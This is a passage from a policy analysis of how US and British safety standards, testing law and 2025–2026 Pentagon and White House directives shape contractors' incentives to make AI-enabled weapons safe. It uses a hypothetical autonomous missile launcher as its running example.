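When the Pentagon contracts with a firm, it can make safety work part of what it pays for. Its main tool is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a standard method for finding and reducing hazards in military systems. The Pentagon amended it slightly in September 2023, and a standards catalogue lists the amended version, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), as the most current. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement from May 2026, still cites 882E, so a method from 2012 continues to govern systems that contain neural networks.

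### What the contract has to cite

The standard binds a firm only if the contract cites it. DeLuca and Vega (2024) point out in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that a Pentagon instruction on engineering requires the government's lead engineer on each programme to apply the standard's method. But the instruction is directed at the engineer, who still has to get the requirement into the contract.

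A contract that cites the standard without further detail commits the firm only to the definitions and the basic process. Much of the more detailed work is in 25 optional tasks, such as analysing how each function could fail, and officials have to order each task by number. Bidders may recommend leaving tasks out if they give reasons. A firm hoping to win a fixed-price contract with a low bid has an obvious motive to recommend this, and an official short of time or expertise may agree.

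The standard defines "contractor" to include government organisations that do development work on acquisition programmes, so it can also apply to a government laboratory building part of a weapon. It would not apply to a tool like RAPID, which airmen wrote without any formal programme.

### Rating a hazard

Suppose a contractor is building a missile launcher with an autonomous engagement function, software that identifies enemy vehicles and fires at them. One hazard is that the software mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one. The resulting strike on friendly troops would be a mishap, the standard's term for an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage.

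The programme first rates how severe the mishap could be. One that could kill someone or destroy $10 million of equipment is "catastrophic", the highest of four levels. A mishap that could kill 30 people gets the same rating as one that could kill a single person, so officials can't use the scale to choose which of those two risks to reduce.

Next comes probability. An appendix offers example figures, which programmes can adopt or replace:

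| Level | Probability of the mishap | Risk if the mishap could kill |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10 per cent or more | High |
| Probable | 1 to 10 per cent | High |
| Occasional | 0.1 to 1 per cent | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium |

The risk level depends heavily on whether the programme measures the chance of a mishap per engagement or over a launcher's service life. Suppose the launcher has a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting friendly troops each time it engages a target. Measured per engagement, the mishap is "remote" and the risk is serious. But if each launcher engages 40 targets during its service life, the chance rises to about 2 per cent, which makes the mishap "probable" and the risk high. An army with 500 such launchers should expect about ten of these strikes over the launchers' service lives. The standard allows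 either measure, provided the programme documents which one it used.

This choice also determines who has to approve the launcher. Before anyone exposes people to a known hazard, a government official must formally accept the remaining risk. Under Pentagon policy, the service's top acquisition official accepts high risks, an executive who oversees a group of programmes accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones. For high and serious risks, a user representative of equivalent rank must also agree. Counting per engagement would therefore let a less senior official approve the same launcher.

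The programme must look for ways to reduce the risk before it asks for a signature. The standard ranks these by how well they work. The first choice is to design the hazard out, for example by building a launcher that can engage only incoming missiles, not vehicles. The remaining options, in order, are design changes that make the mishap less likely or less harmful, safety devices, warnings, and training and written procedures. Programmes should avoid relying on training and procedures alone for a hazard that could kill.

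### Grading the software's control

These probability estimates work best for parts with a record of past failures. An engineer can look up how often a type of valve has stuck, but newly written software has no comparable record. The standard therefore adds a separate procedure for software, based on how much control it has over dangerous hardware. That level of control and the severity of the possible mishap together determine how closely the programme must examine the software.

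For the launcher, the main options are:

| How the launcher fires | Control category | What engineers must analyse | Risk recorded if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fires, and nothing can step in safely in time | Autonomous | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
| Software fires, but an independent safety mechanism has time to stop it | Semi-autonomous | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
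| A person must complete the command to fire, with redundant independent safeguards | Redundant fault tolerant | Requirements, architecture and design | Serious |

Every version also needs in-depth safety testing. Adding an emergency stop to a launcher that fires by itself does not reduce the required work, because a mishap could still kill someone. Requiring a person to complete the command reduces it only if the other safeguards are real. An operator who sees only the model's label and a blurred image is hardly an independent source of information. The firm has some reason to overstate that operator's role, since a lower grade means less work.

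An appendix, which is only guidance, suggests rating a software defect by how many independent barriers remain between it and a death. The risk is high with no barriers, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. A launcher can appear to have two barriers but lose both to the same cause. For example, if it checks for a friendly radio signal and will not fire inside a mapped safe zone, jamming could block both the radio signal and the satellite navigation that the safe zone depends on.

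If the programme leaves out some of the required analysis, the programme manager must decide whether to pay for it or ask for formal acceptance of the higher risk. The standard therefore allows omissions but makes them visible. It also defines acceptable risk as whatever the proper official is willing to accept, so it sets no upper limit. By contrast, a US carmaker can't legally sell a new car that fails a federal safety standard, even to a buyer who knows about the failure and accepts it.

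This flexibility can be justified in war, when a launcher with a known fault may save more soldiers than it endangers, but it leaves a great deal to the judgement of the person who signs. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) includes a planning table of the people with a stake in the safety of naval AI. The entry for the programme manager reads "Pressured to meet military requirement; accepts safety risk", while the entry for the sailor or soldier using the weapon notes an assumption that the AI is safe. The table is the opinion of a few Navy engineers and not a survey, but they work inside the system they are describing.

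### Where learned software defeats the analysis

The strictest level of analysis assumes that engineers can trace each safety requirement to the code that carries it out. If the launcher must not fire at a vehicle sending a friendly signal, an engineer can find the lines that check for the signal, read them, and test what happens with and without the signal. Coverage tools can then show whether the tests exercised every condition in the program that could change its decision.

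A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers set in training, so a reviewer could confirm that every line of code is correct and still not know how the launcher will behave in snow.

Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that engineers probably could not complete the required analysis for a learned function whose failure could kill. Engineers can't test every possible input instead, because even small systems have far too many. Their main advice was to give the software less control. In the launcher example, the function would need a person to complete the command instead of firing by itself, so the standard would no longer require analysis of the code.

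This advice is sensible, but it has two problems. First, the lower level still requires analysis of the software's design, and the same planning table includes the question of what such analysis would mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network. Second, armed forces often want autonomy because a person would be too slow or jamming would cut the radio link. A programme that can't give up autonomy has to record the risk as high and find a senior official to accept it.

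Civil aviation faces the same difficulty. According to slides from a joint committee of SAE International (2025) and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, current certification relies on designs that people can explain and on source code that engineers can trace to requirements. The committee was then aiming to publish a standard for machine learning in aircraft by June 2026. The military was therefore not ignoring a solution that civilian engineers already had.

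The military has been slow to fill the gap in its safety guidance on AI. In January 2021, the Air Force drafted a new edition of the system safety standard MIL-STD-882, called 882F. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reports that the draft's cover letter described the existing guidance on AI as "woefully lacking". The draft included a scheme for grading how critical an AI function is, but the scheme was unfinished.

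A month later, the Pentagon decided to set up a working group to consider whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt an industry standard, which US law favours when practical. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the group identified 31 possible replacements and found only one worth a full evaluation. It rejected that one in December 2022, partly because its risk matrix was optional and its wording would not bind a contractor. Pentagon leaders then told the group to ask standards bodies again and to list the faults in 882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that by October 2024 the group had counted 62 gaps in the standard and a new edition still needed approval.

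The 2023 amendments dealt with civilian harm rather than AI. The plan behind them called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a missile after launch. The amended text adds a definition of civilian harm and lists civilian-harm requirements as an example of the requirements a programme should identify. It does not require an abort function, but a programme manager will now find it harder to claim that the method covers only the military's own people and property.

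Meanwhile, engineers have proposed several ways to fill the gap on AI:

- Green describes 14 tasks that Nagy developed for AI functions, running from requirements to testing. A programme does more of them if it needs more confidence in the function.
- SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, recommends tests that deliberately search for failures. For the launcher, a program might vary the snow, distance and viewing angle in simulated images until the model took a friendly truck for an enemy.
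- *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) makes the case for borrowing from a safety standard for cars, because the military one has little detail on which precautions suit which level of risk.
- Jin and Kapusta (2025), from the Pentagon and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, set out a framework in which developers make explicit claims about an AI system and support each with evidence.

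Deliberately searching for failures seems especially valuable, because a single mistake can disprove a claim of safety even after thousands of successes on ordinary images. But if the search finds nothing, the simulation may only have left out whatever would have made the model fail. Contractors also don't have to adopt any of these proposals unless a contract requires it.

### The British safety case

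Britain's Defence Standard 00-056, which applies through the contract, requires the contractor to make a safety case for what it supplies. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The Ministry of Defence decides whether to accept it.

For the launcher, the contractor might claim that the function will not fire on friendly vehicles in northern Europe. It would have to argue that the training images covered the vehicles and weather there, that the model did well on images not used in training, and that an independent safeguard would catch the remaining errors. If the contractor had no images of snow, a careful reader would notice the gap, and the contractor would have to collect some or exclude snow from the stated use. If it excluded snow, commanders would at least know when not to rely on the launcher.

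This approach suits learned software better than a fixed requirement to analyse code, because the firm can offer any evidence relevant to the claim. The firm must also explain why its evidence is sufficient, whereas a firm following an American task list can complete every task without doing so.

British practice also sets a stricter test, taken from health and safety law, of how much risk may remain. Those responsible must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the earlier drone example, the efficient amount of safety spending was $11.5 million, which left a 1 per cent risk of an accident. If a cost became grossly disproportionate above three dollars per dollar of harm prevented, the firm would have to spend $17 million, reducing the risk to 0.33 per cent. The factor of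 three is only an illustration, since the law sets no number.

A safety case can be biased because its author usually wants the product approved. An engineer told to show that a launcher is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. A long document can also hide a poor argument, as the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft did. The method works only if the ministry or an independent assessor has people who can find the flaws.

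In November 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, a directive on making AI in defence dependable. The ministry's organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and teams must assess and document an AI system's risks throughout its life, including risks from its data and from how people will supervise it. These duties fall on the ministry's own staff and affect a supplier only through the terms officials put in its contract, so in this respect Britain is no stricter than the United States.

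### Testing with ordinary users

Operational testing is meant to show what developers and engineers can miss in years of analysis, such as how a tired 20-year-old uses a launcher in the rain. Typical users try the system in realistic conditions, and the people running the trial are independent of the office buying it.

US law bars the largest weapon programmes, known as major defense acquisition programs, from going beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until they have completed initial operational testing. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, must approve the test plan beforehand. Afterwards the director reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The contractor's employees can't take part in the testing, except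 in roles they would also fill in combat.

The programme has to complete the tests but does not have to pass them. The Pentagon can approve full-rate production after a bad report, although it would have to explain the decision to Congress. Contractors can also build many weapons before that approval, during "low-rate" production. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 F-35 fighters by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

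An operational test is also better at finding common problems than rare ones. Thirty trial engagements without a strike on anything friendly would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. To support a claim that it is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 such engagements. No army will fire that many expensive missiles in a test, so the evidence about rare failures has to come mostly from simulation and engineering analysis.

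Much military AI doesn't have to meet the legal requirement, which applies to major programmes. Congress defined these mainly by cost, and a classifier or planning tool usually costs far too little to count. Congress also excluded programmes on the "middle tier" route, which are meant to produce a working prototype or put equipment into use within five years. Programmes on the software acquisition pathway are generally outside the definition too, regardless of cost.

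The law on other transaction agreements does not require operational testing before production, and if a prototype succeeds, the government can often give the same firm a production contract without another competition. But a programme large enough to count as major is not exempt from testing just because it uses such an agreement. The test office can also choose to oversee smaller and faster programmes, and the armed services can test them on their own initiative. Where the law does not require testing, whether a product is tested depends on officials who are also under pressure to deliver it quickly.

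### The 2025 cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions, as well as work that no statute required, all of which he believed slowed the supply of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is over $6 million for each of the 48 posts cut, so most of the saving would presumably have to come from other spending, such as outside contractors.

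Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes adequately. Supporters of the cuts can point out that the office doesn't run most operational tests. The Army, Navy and Air Force still have their own test organisations, and the director's legal duties remain.

The services' testers are independent of the buying office, but they belong to the same service that wants the weapon. The job of the director's staff was to check whether the trials were hard enough and to tell Congress if they were not. With half as many people, they can closely read fewer test plans and attend fewer trials.

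The cuts probably matter more for AI than for aircraft or ships. The office must still approve test plans for major programmes, so if it runs short of staff, it would probably drop work that the law does not require, which includes most oversight of fast routes and small software programmes. This is an inference from the office's legal duties, not a finding about what its staff have stopped doing.

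In December 2025 the GAO published an audit of how the Pentagon tests weapons. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, Military.com's account of the audit, reports that the department's policies were not fully consistent with four practices the GAO had selected from leading companies:

- involving testers early;
- testing repeatedly as the design changes;
- using digital twins, virtual copies of a system that engineers can test, and linked design data; and
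- getting feedback from users throughout.

The policies of the individual services were generally no better, and the planning documents of the weapon programmes the GAO examined had similar gaps. The GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the other, which was that its test plans should include agreements on getting continuing feedback from users.

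The GAO was concerned largely with speed, because faults found late take longest to fix. It did not measure whether better policies would prevent accidents. But involving testers early could make learned software a good deal safer. Testers who join before the contractor collects its training images can easily ask for images of snow, rather than only reporting that the finished model fails in it. Early involvement takes staff, however, and the Pentagon's central test office now has far fewer people.

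### What acceptance does to the firm's responsibility

Officials accept the remaining risk under the safety standard and, separately, accept the product when the government takes delivery. Each decision affects the contractor.

Accepting the risk makes a named official answerable for the decision to use the launcher. The firm keeps its duties under the contract, but the acceptance may help it in court. The standard requires a hazard log that both sides can read, which records each identified hazard, the measures against it and the official's acceptance. An entry about mistakes in snow, signed by the official, would be excellent evidence of the approval and warning that *Boyle* requires.

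An official's signature should count for less when they accepted a high risk only because nobody could analyse the network. That official chose to use a launcher without knowing its faults, rather than accepting a particular fault in its design.

Accepting the product limits what the government itself can recover from the firm. Under the usual inspection clause in fixed-price supply contracts, acceptance is final unless the product had a hidden defect, the firm committed fraud or something close to it, or the contract provides otherwise. If the product performed poorly in snow, the government could argue that this was a hidden defect, but the firm would answer that a reasonable inspection would have included testing in snow.

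Another standard clause, for expensive equipment, goes further and generally relieves the contractor of liability for damage to government property that a defect causes after acceptance, unless the contractor's managers acted in bad faith or committed wilful misconduct. If the launcher destroys a friendly truck, the Army will often have to pay for it. The clause does not cover claims by soldiers inside the truck, which would depend on *Boyle*.

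In Britain, a manufacturer can remain criminally liable long after the military has accepted its product, as Martin-Baker did over the Red Arrows ejection seat.

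## Military directives on AI and how they changed in 2025 and 2026

MIL-STD-882E gives engineers a method for weapons of every kind. The Pentagon also has policies specifically for autonomy and AI, and in 2026 it and the White House changed their priorities considerably. These policies bind officials, so they affect contractors mainly by changing what officials ask for, reward and refuse.

### What an autonomous weapon has to pass

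Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or things that commanders did not intend to hit. Examples would include hitting a friendly truck mistaken for an enemy one, or a bus mistaken for a missile launcher.

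Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means operational use. Whether the missile launcher in the earlier example needs this senior review depends on how the Army intends to use it:

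| Use of the launcher | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew picks each vehicle, and the launcher tracks and hits it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The crew tells it to attack any tank of a certain model in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| It shoots down missiles aimed at a staffed base, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

In the second case, the crew has chosen a type of target, and the directive does not count that as selecting a target. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment, and non-lethal devices that disable equipment without physical force.

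The reviewers before development are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer. Among other things, they verify that:

- the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or consult an operator;
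- the design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets; and
- the programme has plans for realistic testing.

In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and the reviewers look at results. Tests must have assessed the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The programme also needs a way to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures, such as the first snowfall for a launcher trained in summer.

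The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the officials who sign off decide how much risk is acceptable, as they do under MIL-STD-882E. It also does not require a person to approve each shot, though many people believe it does.

The directive's testing rules apply to more weapons than its senior review does. Even semi-autonomous weapons and those exempt from the review must undergo realistic developmental and operational testing, whichever procurement route the programme uses, and must undergo further testing when their software changes. US law guarantees operational testing only for major programmes, so the directive may be the main reason anyone runs such tests on a small armed drone. However, the service that wants the drone largely decides how demanding the tests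 are.

### What the senior review can miss

Formal development starts fairly late, after a preliminary design review, so early prototypes do not need approval. If the Pentagon plans to develop and field a weapon, the directive calls for one review before formal development and another before fielding. A firm that arrives with a finished drone, built with its investors' money, may therefore face only the review before fielding. The possibility of refusal gives the firm some reason to take care, but changes are expensive once the drone is built.

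A supplier can also save time if its product counts as semi-autonomous. For example, a drone's software may be able to choose targets, but the version on sale always requires an operator's confirmation first. The directive requires a review if the drone has any mode in which it is "intended" to work autonomously, and officials who decide that no review is necessary should document why. Commanders must get approval before later switching the drone to a use that requires it. How clear these safeguards are depends on the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

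The directive excludes some products, including cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones and any system that is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A program that recommends targets to a headquarters probably does not count as a weapon, though its mistakes could kill as many people as a weapon's could.

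The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The waiver covers only the review, so the weapon still has to go through testing.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through it, and in 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. Firms may have avoided building weapons that needed it, officials may have classified such weapons as exempt, or the reviews may be secret. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to advise officials. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that this turned a vague process into a usable procedure without imposing major new limits.

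### The ethical principles and the tenets

In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles, under which the Pentagon's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two are the most relevant to safety. A "reliable" system has well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests it for those uses throughout its life. A "governable" one lets people deactivate it if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

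A May 2021 memorandum set six responsible AI tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust in the AI they use, how the Pentagon develops and buys AI, how it sets requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and staff training. The tenets favour verification and real-time monitoring, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

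The principles have some force for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them and requires senior reviewers to check that it is. The tenets are weaker. A GAO review found that officials followed them unevenly, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that they come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". A contractor has no duty under the principles or the tenets unless its contract creates one, and neither gives an injured person grounds to sue.

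### What the January 2026 strategy rewards

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI, data and innovation. In the AI strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) tells its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Several of the strategy's orders change what a supplier gains by being careful.

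The defence department's AI strategy gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also tells the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This puts suppliers that set such limits, such as Anthropic, at a disadvantage. President Trump ordered agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*.

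A usage limit can be a safety measure as well as a moral objection. A British contractor with no images of snow could exclude snow from the stated use in its safety case. An American firm that accepts the new clause cannot forbid officials to use its model in snow. It can still warn them that the model fails there, and *Boyle* gives it a reason to. Leaving the decision to the military may be right in a war, since a commander with nothing better might accept the risk, but it also gives the firm less reason to worry about conditions it never tested. After *Hencely*, a firm is better protected when the military directed the conduct that caused the harm.

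The strategy also requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". A vendor that delivers at once will score better on this criterion than one that spends two months on military testing. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 a day for 30 days. That is feasible for a chatbot if a computer can check the answers, but not for anything that needs a field trial, and the trials have to be repeated for each new model.

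There is a reasonable case for the rule. A new model may be more reliable than the one it replaces, and the public will have found some of its faults during the first month. The rule does not obviously apply to a targeting model that a contractor sells only to armed forces, because such a model has no public release.

Other parts of the strategy do affect military-only products. It sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including AI agents to help manage battles and a scheme for turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The AI office must measure how fast each project deploys its product and report monthly to the deputy secretary. It also ranks other AI projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions.

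The strategy includes no measure of safety. The Italian utility's suppliers improved after the utility announced that it would score them on safety and quality, and a military supplier will probably respond to its customer's scores too. Usage figures may fall if soldiers abandon a dangerous tool, but they will not reflect harm to civilians who never use it.

The under secretary for research and engineering also had to set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* says this includes any such requirement that slows the delivery of AI. The board cannot waive the rule on operational testing of major programmes, because Congress wrote it. But the Pentagon itself set MIL-STD-882E, the ethical principles and Directive 3000.09. Under Directive 3000.09, only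 the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the strategy does not explain whether the board could override that.

The possibility of a waiver gives suppliers a reason to delay required tests, even if the board seldom grants one. Suppose two firms are competing and a rule requires $2 million of bad-weather trials. If one firm runs the trials early and the board later waives the rule, that firm has spent the money for no commercial benefit, while a rival that waited has saved it.

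The under secretary for research and engineering, who is in charge of the board, also has safety duties under Directive 3000.09. The under secretary oversees standards for developmental testing and is one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The AI office has since moved under the same official and is being restructured, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Someone who knows the tests well may be good at spotting useless ones, but the under secretary is now also responsible for speed, which will be much easier to demonstrate each month than safety.

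One order could make suppliers more careful by requiring programme managers to insist on open interfaces, which let another company replace a component without the prime contractor's help. In the earlier drone example, the Pentagon had a one in four chance of switching suppliers after an accident, and the accident risk was 8 per cent. If open interfaces raised that chance to one in two, the firm would spend $4.6 million on safety and the risk would fall to 4 per cent. This works only if the Pentagon actually drops suppliers over accidents, and someone also has to test the new combination of parts.

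### What NSPM-11 adds

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It rescinds President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and the guidance issued under it. That guidance had banned some uses of AI. For uses it called high-impact, it required agencies to assess the risks, test in realistic conditions and keep monitoring, though senior officials could grant waivers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

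The new memorandum requires agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to test it rigorously. Its demanding definition of robustness covers performance outside the conditions a system was designed for, so a launcher trained for northern Europe would have to cope to some degree with a desert. If agencies turn these requirements into contract terms, as the law firm analysis in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* expects, suppliers with good test results should benefit. But the memorandum gives no figures for these qualities and states that nobody can enforce it against the government in court.

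It also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on modification is good for safety because a vendor that retrains a model without telling officials invalidates the tests they relied on.

The ban on disabling is harder to judge. Troops could die if a supplier switched off their software during a battle, whether over a dispute or by mistake. But a supplier might discover after delivery that its model mistakes ambulances for missile launchers. A carmaker that found a comparable defect would have to recall its cars. The supplier could warn the military, which would then decide whether to stop using the model. The wording does not make clear whether the supplier could keep an emergency shutdown even with the government's agreement. The ban favours vendors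 that install a model on the government's own computers over those that run it remotely, since a remote host can usually cut off access.

The strongest penalty is the loss of contracts. As far as the law allows, agency heads "shall direct" the termination of contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, including their work as subcontractors. An agency can make exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two of the president's assistants. If an agency terminates a contract for default, the supplier may also have to pay the extra cost of a replacement.

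Reliability is one of the memorandum's policies, so in principle an agency could drop a firm that kept delivering faulty software. According to the analysis on Mondaq, however, the order is directed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The policies are instructions to agencies, so it is hard for a firm to know what conduct would breach them. One of them is to make the most advanced models available "without delay". A firm that repeatedly held back updates it thought unsafe might reasonably worry that an official would see a pattern of breaches.

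### Updates that were due in September

NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. No updated version was publicly known by early December. Under a law passed in 2023, the secretary must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, so the committees may learn of a change before the public does.

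A revised targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish, gives some idea of what the military wants. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm and acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If the doctrine's forecast is right, more products will need the senior review, unless the update to the directive exempts them.

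The 3 September deadline also applied to a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a category that includes weapons. Under NSPM-11, the policy should be as consistent as is appropriate with M-25-21, the White House memorandum that requires agencies to test high-impact civilian AI before using it. Applying the same duty to targeting software would restore much of what disappeared with NSM-25. It is unclear whether the responsible officials have issued the policy. Without it, Directive 3000.09 still requires testing for weapons, but software that only recommends targets may be subject to no comparable rule beyond the Pentagon's new software instruction, which lets the organisation that wants the software set the benchmark.

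NSPM-11 also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, which officials had to submit to the White House for review by 3 October. These could matter more to suppliers than the general policies. A small procurement office that does not know how to test a classifier could adopt a standard method, and a firm could know before starting work what evidence the government will want.

### The statute on AI security

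Statutes are harder to set aside than memoranda, but Congress has used them mostly to protect military AI from enemies. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to write cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it buys and to include them in its procurement rules, so they will bind contractors. The requirements must cover threats such as model theft and "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model.

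These requirements should help a firm detect sabotage, such as someone labelling pictures of friendly trucks as enemy launchers. But a firm could meet them without collecting any pictures of trucks in snow, and the finished model could then mistake friendly trucks for launchers anyway. Some precautions, such as recording where each image came from, would help with both problems. Still, a contractor with a limited budget now has a statutory reason to spend it on security. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that statute, whereas the safety rules for most military AI have no such protection.

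### Project Agincourt and a command that buys its own weapons

Hegseth has also been changing who buys autonomous weapons. In a memo reported in July 2026, he ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, the leaders of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon initiative whose chief executive is Owen West, set deadlines for creating the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

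The Pentagon wants the command in place by October 2027 and plans to ask Congress to give it "acquisition and service-like authorities", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Congress may not agree, as the title suggests.

Most combatant commands fight with equipment that the Army, Navy and Air Force buy for them, but Special Operations Command can also buy its own. If the new command got similar powers, the people ordering a drone would belong to the same organisation as the people flying it. That should help operators, since a commander who approved a poor design would have to deal with the crashes. It would help civilians less, and the same commander would be responsible for both demanding quick delivery and judging the testing.

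The current Directive 3000.09 does not fully cover such a command. It makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the Pentagon's agencies responsible for designing and testing autonomous weapons safely. Other combatant commanders mainly have to use the weapons only in the ways they were tested and approved for. The overdue update would need to extend the design and testing duties to any new command that develops or buys its own autonomous weapons.

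### Removing delay or removing checks

Under the January strategy, the department must eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes test and evaluation. Supporters and critics of these changes can both cite this instruction. It could mean removing whatever slows testing, such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself an obstacle. Defense One (2026) also counted "responsible AI" among the blockers, although that term is not in the strategy's list.

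The difference matters because two policies that both put weapons into use sooner can have opposite effects on safety. In the earlier drone example, a military buyer accepted a 4 per cent accident risk when each dollar of testing caused a delay that commanders would pay three dollars to avoid. If the Pentagon reorganises its reviews so that a dollar of testing causes only one dollar's worth of delay, testing becomes cheaper overall, so the buyer does more of it and the risk falls to 2 per cent. If the reviews stay as slow as before but leaders persuade officials to value the delay at seven dollars, the buyer cuts testing and accepts an 8 per cent risk.

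Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must use one another's test results. These rules reduce delay without losing information, at least for a jammer that works the same way at every base. For a learned model, a new climate could be a material change, but someone has to recognise it as one before the review can be repeated.

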